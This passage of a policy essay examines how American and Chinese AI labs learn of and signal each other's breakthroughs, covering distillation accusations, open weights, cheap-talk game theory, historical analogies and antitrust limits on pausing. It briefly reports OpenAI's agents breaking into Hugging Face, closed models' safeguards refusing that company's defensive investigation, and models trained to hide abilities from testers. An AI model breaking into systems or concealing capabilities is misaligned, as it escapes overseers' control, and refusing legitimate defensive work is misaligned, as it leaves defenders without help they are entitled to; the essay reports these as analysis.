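| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
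| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Some of this growth may come from better detection. In June Anthropic told the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The total Anthropic gave in September, which covered May to July, was five times as large. The periods overlap for most of May and June, so either the traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic had missed much of it the first time.

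OpenAI made similar complaints in a February memo to a House committee, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Toner says Google reported such attacks too.

The US government then made the same accusation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax,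 StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Senior people from Z.ai and StepFun had signed statements at the scientists' dialogues, so the list included two of the Chinese companies most willing to meet foreigners.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The Chinese developers had released those models for anyone to use, which weakens the comparison. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms, but said China was willing to hold professional discussions. Xinhua's report contains no answer to the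 charge about false accounts.

Alibaba had not commented when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Neither side has shown how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. Exchanges are easy to count, but a lab might discard most of the answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese progress has made them look less effective than they are. If Anthropic is right, Chinese labs are further behind than their models make them appear and would slip back without access to American models' answers, whereas if the ministry is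 right, they would keep up anyway. Washington's reaction to a strong new Chinese model would probably depend heavily on which account it believed.

The copying also gave Anthropic an unusual view of a Chinese competitor's unreleased work. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see that the company wanted help with programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic believed what it learned because MiniMax had not meant to reveal it.

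These accusations make legitimate contact harder. A safety team at Zhipu could not buy access to Claude to run the kind of tests OpenAI ran on it in 2025. If the team went through a reseller, Anthropic would probably mistake it for a distiller. By October, Anthropic was reporting that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

### Papers and people

The companies and their researchers reveal far more in publications than in meetings. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead. Still, a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author.

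The series that Bucknall and colleagues use leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show whether the quarrels of 2026 have reduced joint work. More recent numbers cover all Chinese output, not only joint work. Concordia's database shows Chinese output rising from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. Labenz puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred.

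Chinese researchers follow American work closely. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where the slides credited METR, Redwood Research and other Western groups as inspiration. He reports that a big Chinese technology company has an AI agent read the American debate on AI safety and write a daily report on it. Americans follow Chinese work less closely. Labenz could find no coverage of the Tsinghua launch in English.

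Even safety researchers don't publish everything. At an event around the Shanghai conference, Labenz came across a presentation on confining a model's dangerous knowledge to particular parts of the model so that its owner could switch them off. Anthropic had worked on a very similar idea with another American company. The podcast's team searched for the Chinese work in English and Chinese and found no paper, so an American engineer would have needed to attend the presentation, or know someone who did, to learn about it.

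Researchers who change employers carry knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed. The best-known link between the two countries' industries through such researchers is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in China that Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers in both countries and elsewhere adopted them.

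It is harder to say how many people move between the rivals today. According to EconoTimes, 41% of authors in a Carnegie Endowment sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China in 2025, and 34% worked in the United States. These figures don't show where the researchers worked before. Joining a rival country's lab is also a slow way to pass on news, and people who do it usually still have to keep their old employer's secrets.

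### Open weights and the Hugging Face attack

A company can learn more from a rival's open-weight model than from a paper, because it can run whatever tests it likes on the model without asking permission. In June 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). American companies also build products on Chinese models. Maxwell notes that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Chinese engineers can't examine GPT-5.5 or Claude in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights.

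Hugging Face, an American company, unexpectedly came to depend on this openness when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Its staff first tried to defend themselves with closed American models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the models' safeguards blocked them. Someone investigating an attack often has to ask the same questions as someone planning one. The staff switched to an open Chinese model, which Xiao identifies as one of Z.ai's.

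The story suits Delangue, whose business is sharing open models, but it shows that a company can get help from a rival country without anyone there agreeing to help or even knowing about the attack. At around the same time, according to Anthropic, Z.ai was sending Claude millions of questions through false accounts. One American complaint about distilled models is that their safeguards are weak, but that weakness may have helped Hugging Face. If Z.ai's model had refused dangerous-looking requests as readily as the American models did, Hugging Face might have had to look elsewhere.

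### How soon would a rival find out?

If Z.ai or DeepSeek made a breakthrough and released the model's weights as usual, American engineers could download them and start measuring the model's abilities the same day. But they would be learning of the breakthrough months after the first promising results. They might also not learn how the company had achieved it, because weights do not record the steps of training. That is why people in Washington could argue about whether Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 even though its weights were open.

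Technical reports reveal some of what a company is doing, as DeepSeek's did for R1. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek wrote in its report on a later model, V4, that it trailed the best models by about three to six months. The admission was useful, but a company has less to lose by publishing its methods when it is behind. Lawfare also reported that DeepSeek had tried to train V4 on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. That failure matters more than V4's test scores to an American official who wants to know how fast China could move without American chips.

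Chinese companies may become less open as their models become more capable. Concordia's briefs from autumn 2026 cover Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's offensive hacking. They also cover new Chinese export controls on AI, but Concordia does not expect these to end open-weight releases.

An American breakthrough would stay hidden for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results and give customers access when they launch a model, but they may have been using it internally for months. Even after the launch, a Chinese lab could study only the model's answers. A lab three to six months behind might not understand the advance until it had reproduced it.

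Beijing could try to find out sooner by spying. Such theft appears feasible: Hashim and colleagues reported that security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI in September 2026 and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. But stealing the method behind a breakthrough would prove to Beijing that the Americans had pulled ahead, and probably wouldn't reveal what they planned to do with it.

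## What can a private channel credibly say about a breakthrough?

A lab that made a breakthrough could tell its rivals about it so that they would not need to spy to find out, but they would have to decide whether to believe the lab. They could reasonably believe a warning that they can test for themselves, or a demonstration of what a new model can do. They would learn almost nothing from a denial they could not check. Even learning the truth might not calm them, because two rivals who discover that they are nearly level may race harder.

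### Who gains by lying?

Someone at a lab could send a foreign counterpart roughly five kinds of message about a breakthrough.

| Message | Who might send it falsely | What the listener could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We have no such advance" | A lab that wants to use its lead before rivals react | Very little |
| "We have one" | A lab that is behind and wants to deter rivals or impress investors | A demonstration |
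| "It is smaller than reported" | A lab with a large advance that wants to be left alone | Whatever the lab chooses to show |
| "It is dangerous, and here is the warning sign" | A lab that wants to delay a rival's release | The same test, run on the listener's own models |
| "We have paused" | A lab that wants its rivals to pause while it carries on | Product launches, but not work inside the lab |

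Alarming news is easier for a lab to prove than reassuring news, because a demonstration can prove that a model has an ability but not that the lab has nothing better in reserve. If a model fails a hard task in front of a visitor, the engineers may have brought out a weaker model.

People also pretend to have made advances. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up the race, but the US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States sped up its own missile production. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. A request to inspect the Soviet missiles would have made the boast harder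 to sustain.

A warning about a shared danger has the best chance of being believed. Suppose an American lab finds that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their abilities from testers. It could send a Chinese lab the test that revealed the problem. The Chinese engineers would not need to trust the Americans, because they could run the test themselves, and a false warning would waste only a few days. But if the problem appeared only in models much stronger than theirs, they would have nothing to run the test on. They would have to take the warning on trust when the Americans were far ahead and might well want to slow them down.

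A claim to have paused is harder to believe. A lab can say it has paused without making the large sacrifice a real pause requires, and it has a reason to, because every lab would like its rivals to stop. A lab training at full speed could send the same message as one that had shut down its training runs.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Demonstrating a new model is close to verifiable disclosure, but a lab's denial that it has one is close to cheap talk.

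Cheap talk can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act without knowing it, where the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range in which the number lies.

To see why, imagine that a lab's lead over its rival could be anything from zero to twelve months, with every value equally likely. The rival will respond to whatever lead it expects. The lab would like a response suited to a lead one month shorter than the real one. It doesn't want the rival to be badly wrong, though, because a badly mistaken rival might blunder into a crisis. (Assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants.)

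If the lab gave an exact figure, it would be tempted to understate its lead by a month. The rival would expect this and add a month back, so the lab would subtract more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the lab could still truthfully say either "under eight months" or "over eight months". The rival would treat the first as four months and the second as ten. A lab exactly eight months ahead wants the rival to respond as if the lead were seven months, which is halfway between four and ten, so it has no preference between the two statements. Labs with shorter leads prefer the rival to think four, and labs with longer leads prefer ten, so none of them gains by lying.

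This only works if the two sides want similar things. If the lab wanted the rival to act as if the lead were at least three months shorter than it is, even the two rough messages would fail, and the rival might as well ignore the lab. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that the sender can reveal everything when both sides have the same interests, but that talk conveys no useful information when one side's gain is always the other's loss. American and Chinese labs' interests are nearly the same when they discuss terrorists making a virus, but much less similar when they discuss who is ahead.

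*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses similar reasoning to explain why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. In its example, two states argue over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain to win, each expects to gain $80 from war, and they cannot split $100 so that both get $80. If they shared everything they knew about their armies, they could not both remain certain of victory, and they could find a split that both preferred to fighting.

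Rival states may not share their private information, because each wants a better deal. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, while a strong one may hide a weapon that its enemy could otherwise prepare for. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. If a threat to fight would have made Germany back down, Britain had a reason to make the threat whether or not it meant to fight, so Germany could not have learned Britain's intentions from its answer.

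AI labs have reasons to hide weaknesses as well as strengths. For example, a Chinese lab might keep quiet about a failed training run in case Americans exploited the news.

### What would make a message costly?

Fearon argues that a signal can be informative if sending it exposes the sender to a loss that would put off a bluffer. States can send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or supporting troops abroad. A leader can also make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon.

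Labs could do similar things. A lab could publish a model's weights and give up much of the advantage they provided, or postpone a launch its customers expected and lose the income. It could let in an outside examiner, at some risk to its trade secrets. Or it could publicly promise to pause, so that employees and journalists could embarrass it if it didn't stop.

A private channel weakens that last method. Privacy helps people talk frankly, but it also makes their promises less credible, because a lab loses little with customers or voters if it breaks a promise that only one foreign scientist heard.

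Scientists who talk for years can partly make up for this, because each has a reputation to protect. Fearon allows that reputation can make talk credible if the parties meet often enough in similar situations. But a breakthrough may happen only once, and a lab might value the lead more than a scientist's reputation.

Costly signals can be dangerous. A state that mobilises its army to prove it is serious may start the war it hoped to avoid. Likewise, an AI lab could prove it had an exceptional hacking model by publishing the weights, but then criminals could use the model too.

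### How much is a denial worth?

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an American lab has made a breakthrough, and a scientist they know asks the lab whether it has. The lab would always deny it if it had made no breakthrough, and would still deny it nine times in ten if it had.

Now imagine 1,000 such cases. In 700 the lab has no breakthrough, and it truthfully denies having one. In the other 300 it has one, and it lies in 270 cases and admits it in 30. The officials would hear 970 denials, of which 270 would be false:

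270 ÷ 970 ≈ 28%

So the denial lowers their estimate only from 30% to about 28%, because a lab that had made a breakthrough would usually deny it too. The lab tells the truth in 730 of the 1,000 cases, but in 700 of those it has no breakthrough to hide.

Suppose next that an outside check exposes half of the false denials and never accuses an honest lab. It would catch 135 of the 270 lies and leave 835 unexposed denials, of which 135 would be false:

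135 ÷ 835 ≈ 16%

An imperfect check therefore gives officials far better evidence than the lab's word alone. A check that catches half of lies improves their evidence exactly as much as if labs with breakthroughs lied half as often. It might also discourage lying, since a lab with an even chance of being caught might prefer to say nothing.

Even so, 16% may be too high. To bring the estimate down to 5%, the check would have to catch about 86% of the lies. False accusations could also make the channel itself a source of alarm. If the check wrongly accused one honest lab in ten, about a third of its accusations would be false.

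Officials who start out more suspicious are harder to reassure and would probably still be worried afterward. If they began at 60%, the same denial would lower their estimate only to 57%, and a denial that survived the check would lower it to 40%.

Checking would not make the officials calmer on average, because their estimate averaged over all 1,000 cases would still be 30%. In 165 of those cases, the lab admits the breakthrough or the check exposes it, and the officials become certain that their rival is ahead. A better channel makes them calmer when there is no breakthrough and more alarmed when there is one, so its value depends largely on what they do when alarmed.

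### Can knowing more make a race worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

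A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams that know each other's capabilities can push each other into taking risks. Suppose the stronger team is 0.3 ahead and chooses complete safety. The weaker team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. That would give it nearly a 70% chance of success, which at the highest enmity is much better than losing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking, which happens when:

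leader's safety = gap between the teams ÷ *e*

With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. It takes large risks if it is weak, but can afford more caution if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

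| Conditions | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Both known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three rows, but it includes ignorance of one's own capability, which a lab that has just made a breakthrough cannot choose. For a private channel, the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Sharing information raises the risk when μ is large, because two capable teams may find out that they are close, but lowers it in the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than ability.

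These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster harms everyone equally. Information about rivals is always true, and the teams cannot lie, bargain or agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might escape the race by building trust and coordinating, and note that secrecy could make this harder.

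Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck to the model. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is:

*P* = exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. If states discover a large gap, they compete less because the weaker one has little hope of catching up, but if the gap is small, they cut back on safety to get ahead. Openness is safer when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning and even close rivals stay fairly careful. Secrecy can be safer when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because close rivals then cut corners drastically. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at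 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m* passes about 6.

The researchers also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster by running dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes the race riskier, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This assumption probably fits AI better than the original one, since every frontier lab runs powerful models.

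It's hard to say what *m* is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive in new fields, where nobody knows which ideas will work, and more decisive when researchers can predict progress confidently. The regular gains on coding tests that Meserole described to Congress suggest a decisive race. A surprising new training method suggests a less decisive one, because the weaker lab could also have found it by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make states behave as though the race were more decisive than it is.

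Some of their historical examples fit the theory better than others. When the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States was close behind. The Americans sped up and launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. The researchers count this as a case where secrecy helped, but the superpowers already had vastly larger arsenals, so it is weak evidence about close rivals. Sputnik is the better comparison for two frontier labs, and in that case true news that everyone believed made the race faster.

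Information may do more good if the two sides can also make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. News of who is ahead could help the two sides agree on terms. But the deal lasts only while both sides gain more from keeping it than from racing.

### Two messages from wartime Germany

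After the war, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In 1941, two German physicists sent news of the German work abroad through private contacts.

Fritz Houtermans had recently come out of a Gestapo prison when he asked Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist about to leave for the United States, to memorise a message. According to *Fritz Reiche and the Emergency Committee* (Bederson, 2005), which draws on a book by Thomas Powers, the message was that the German government was serious about making atomic bombs and the Americans should hurry. Houtermans also warned that Werner Heisenberg and others were trying to hold the work back, but could not resist the pressure for much longer.

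Reiche left Berlin in March 1941 and delivered the message at Princeton to a group of scientists that included Eugene Wigner, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe. They had good reason to take it seriously, because Houtermans had risked his life to send it, and he was unlikely to have done that for idle gossip. Still, someone who badly wanted Germany to lose might have exaggerated the danger to make the Americans hurry.

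Powers concluded that the message had no significant effect on its listeners' thinking. Bederson points out that Einstein had written his letter to President Roosevelt almost two years earlier, although Reiche's son later believed the message had influenced it. American scientists already feared a German bomb, and a warning from inside Germany made that fear more credible but gave them little new to do. The message was also a call to race, so it could never have calmed them.

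That September, Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr, his old friend and mentor, in German-occupied Copenhagen. As a leading figure in the German nuclear programme, Heisenberg knew far more about his country's work than most scientists in a private channel would. He told Bohr that atomic bombs were possible, that Germany had a programme, and that such weapons might decide a long war. That much is beyond question, according to the introduction to one of Heisenberg's letters in The New York Review of Books. People have argued ever since about what he wanted Bohr to conclude.

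Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who went to Copenhagen with Heisenberg, told the broadcaster WGBH that they had hoped Bohr would mediate an agreement among physicists on both sides not to build a bomb. Heisenberg was supposed to explain that Germany probably couldn't make one anyway. He spoke outdoors to avoid the secret police, and began very cautiously. Weizsäcker said Bohr became too upset to listen to the rest once he realised that Heisenberg was talking about real weapons.

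Bohr remembered a very different message. Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) describes letters that he drafted to Heisenberg from 1957 onwards but never sent. In them he recalled that Heisenberg was confident of German victory and said that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". Bohr wrote the drafts at least sixteen years after the visit. The Niels Bohr Archive dates the earliest to after he saw Heisenberg's version in the Danish edition of a popular book, so annoyance may have sharpened his memory. Weizsäcker and Heisenberg also had strong reasons after the war to remember trying to prevent a Nazi bomb. Gottstein's *New insights?* (2002) argues that Bohr's and Heisenberg's recollections are compatible, and they could be, if Heisenberg opened with the alarming part and never got to the rest.

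The conversation might have failed even if Heisenberg had spoken clearly. His wife Elisabeth later wrote that he had wanted to signal that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb. He hoped the Americans might then abandon their own project and, secretly, that this would keep an atomic bomb from falling on Germany. A German physicist would have wanted the Americans to stop whether or not his own country was building a bomb, so a sensible listener would have discounted the message heavily. Bohr also wondered who had authorised Heisenberg to reveal a secret military programme. If the German government had, the message might have been a trick, and if nobody had, Heisenberg could not promise anything on Germany's behalf.

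Germany abandoned its effort to build a bomb by the middle of 1942, after Heisenberg persuaded officials that it would be too large and uncertain for wartime. The American project was getting under way by then, and Bohr advised the scientists at Los Alamos after escaping from Denmark in 1943. The most important fact about the German programme was now that it had given up on a bomb, which was reassuring, but Bohr had left his last talk with Heisenberg believing something close to the opposite. The two men took different messages from that talk, as the two sides did in the quarrel over nuclear inspections twenty years later.

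### He Jiankui's confidants

In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Several American scientists had known for months what he was doing.

In February, He had told Matthew Porteus of Stanford University that he planned to go ahead. Porteus called the plan reckless and urged him to talk to senior scientists in China. In April, He emailed Craig Mello, a Nobel Prize winner, to say that a woman was pregnant. Mello objected to the risk to the child and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until the news came out. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, had advised him to get ethical approval and also heard about the pregnancy.

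He Jiankui used this channel to tell Americans about his breakthrough months before governments or the public heard of it, and his news was true. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was ambitious and wanted the approval of famous colleagues. But the Americans he told generally took him seriously enough to object or offer advice, and other people can eventually check a claim about a birth.

Their objections did not stop him, and none of them warned the public. They had heard the news in confidence and had no obvious authority to report it to. A journalist broke the story after finding He's trial in a Chinese registry. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year, and Stanford cleared its own scientists of wrongdoing.

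He wasn't speaking for a rival government or competing with the Americans, so they had less reason to suspect a trick than an AI lab would. Even so, the people who received the warning didn't pass it on. An American engineer whose friend at a Chinese lab mentioned a dangerous new model might also keep quiet, particularly if reporting it could put the friend in prison.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek announced its breakthrough publicly on 20 January 2025, when it released the weights and a technical report for R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. Engineers abroad could run R1 themselves, so they soon confirmed that it was nearly as good as OpenAI's best public reasoning model.

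They could not check what it had cost. Many news reports said that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The figure came from a report that DeepSeek had published in December on an earlier model, V3, which became the base for R1. DeepSeek had calculated it like this:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The December report stated plainly that this figure covered only V3's official training, not the cost of earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and the cost of buying the chips. But readers compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, so it looked as though DeepSeek had made frontier AI almost free.

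On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Some Americans instead suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a large stock of restricted chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the general fall in the price of training, and that export controls mattered more than ever. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, largely on AI. They had probably settled much of this before R1 appeared, but news of a close Chinese rival clearly did not slow them down.

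DeepSeek gave a fuller account in *Nature* that September, after outside scientists had reviewed the paper. It reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000, using 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Some headlines presented this as the price of the whole model, so readers repeated the earlier mistake with a smaller number. DeepSeek also acknowledged owning some of Nvidia's more restricted A100 chips, which it had used in early experiments. It told reviewers that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although V3 had learned from web pages that probably included AI-written text.

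By then investors and politicians had been reacting to the first number for eight months. A DeepSeek engineer with a friend at an American lab could have cleared up the misreading with one phone call in January by pointing to the sentence in the December report. But the engineer could not have settled how many chips DeepSeek had. American rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to deny owning them whether or not it did.

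## When does competition law stop AI companies from talking?

DeepSeek and OpenAI are competitors, so competition law limits what their engineers may agree to when they talk. American AI companies run little legal risk when they warn each other about a security flaw or a dangerous new capability. They run a much larger risk if they agree to slow down, especially if the agreement is binding. Yet a company has the most reason to believe a rival's promise to pause when that promise is binding.

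### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this more narrowly than its wording. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

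Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves have broken the law, however good their reasons. If they instead test a new oven together, a court would ask whether customers gain more than they lose.

If companies break competition law, customers can sue for three times their losses, state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest offences as crimes.

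Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so Anthropic can slow down on its own. Competitors rarely write down an illegal agreement, so courts often have to infer one from the companies' conduct, and a private exchange of information can be part of the evidence. If executives from Google and OpenAI compared launch plans in May and both companies postponed their launches in June, a jury might well conclude that they had agreed to wait. Without the meeting, the delays might show only that both companies had run into engineering trouble.

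Companies can also break the law by exchanging information, even if they don't agree on prices. In a 1969 case against the Container Corporation of America, makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, what they were charging particular customers. They had not promised to keep to any price, but the Supreme Court still found that they had broken section 1, because the exchange tended to stabilise prices. In a 1978 case about plasterboard, the Court added that such exchanges aren't always illegal, and that much depends on how the industry is organised and what the companies tell each other. Frontier AI has few sellers, which counts against the companies. Old or averaged figures are generally safer to share than plans for next month.

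### Four conversations

Sharing a security flaw carries the least antitrust risk of the conversations AI companies might want to have. Suppose Anthropic shows Google a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Both can make their products safer, and neither learns when the other will launch or what it will charge. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition. Most of what members share through the Frontier Model Forum seems to be of this kind.

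A warning about a dangerous capability should usually be lawful too, but it can show competitors how far a lab has got with an unreleased product. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests the companies may have feared that regulators would look harder at tests of unreleased models. A cautious lab could send a competitor the test that exposed the danger and a description of the result, but leave out the model's price and launch date.

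Telling a competitor the launch date is riskier. A lab hurries when it fears that a rival may launch first. If it knows that the rival will wait until March, it can take its time, and customers wait longer for a better model. Announcing the date publicly is usually less suspicious, because customers can use it to plan. A lab may have a good safety reason to share a date privately, such as giving others time to fix security flaws that its new model could exploit. The lab would be wise to record that reason and share nothing else about its plans.

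Agreeing to slow down is much riskier legally, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright. Felstead examines a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other labs stop developing similar models. Work resumes once researchers have dealt with the danger and the model meets set safety thresholds.

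The legal risk depends on what makes the labs pause. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, a court would have little to object to. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most risk. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and decide when the labs must pause. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

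Labs would be more likely to trust a pause if each one had to commit to it, notify the others, submit to checks and face consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use these same features to prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored AI pause, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider whether the lab was willing to spend years in court testing that.

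Even an agreement to help the government could raise antitrust concerns. A 2026 executive order called for companies to give the government a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* imagines several companies that would each allow more time, but fear losing business if their competitors don't. Antitrust fears would probably stop them from agreeing to a longer review.

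OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that it would probably be legal for OpenAI to stop competing if it made that decision alone. But the other lab would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead also notes that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify, and doubts whether OpenAI will ever carry out the commitment.

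### Guidelines and a precedent

Until recently, companies had some official guidance on working with competitors, in guidelines published in 2000 by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. A safety project by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have exceeded the market-share limit of the first zone, but might have qualified for the second. The zones did not cover agreements that courts condemn outright, so they would have been little help with a binding pause.

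The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, voted against withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market think tanks asked them to cover AI security. When Just Security's article appeared that summer, the agencies had not yet issued guidance on AI security.

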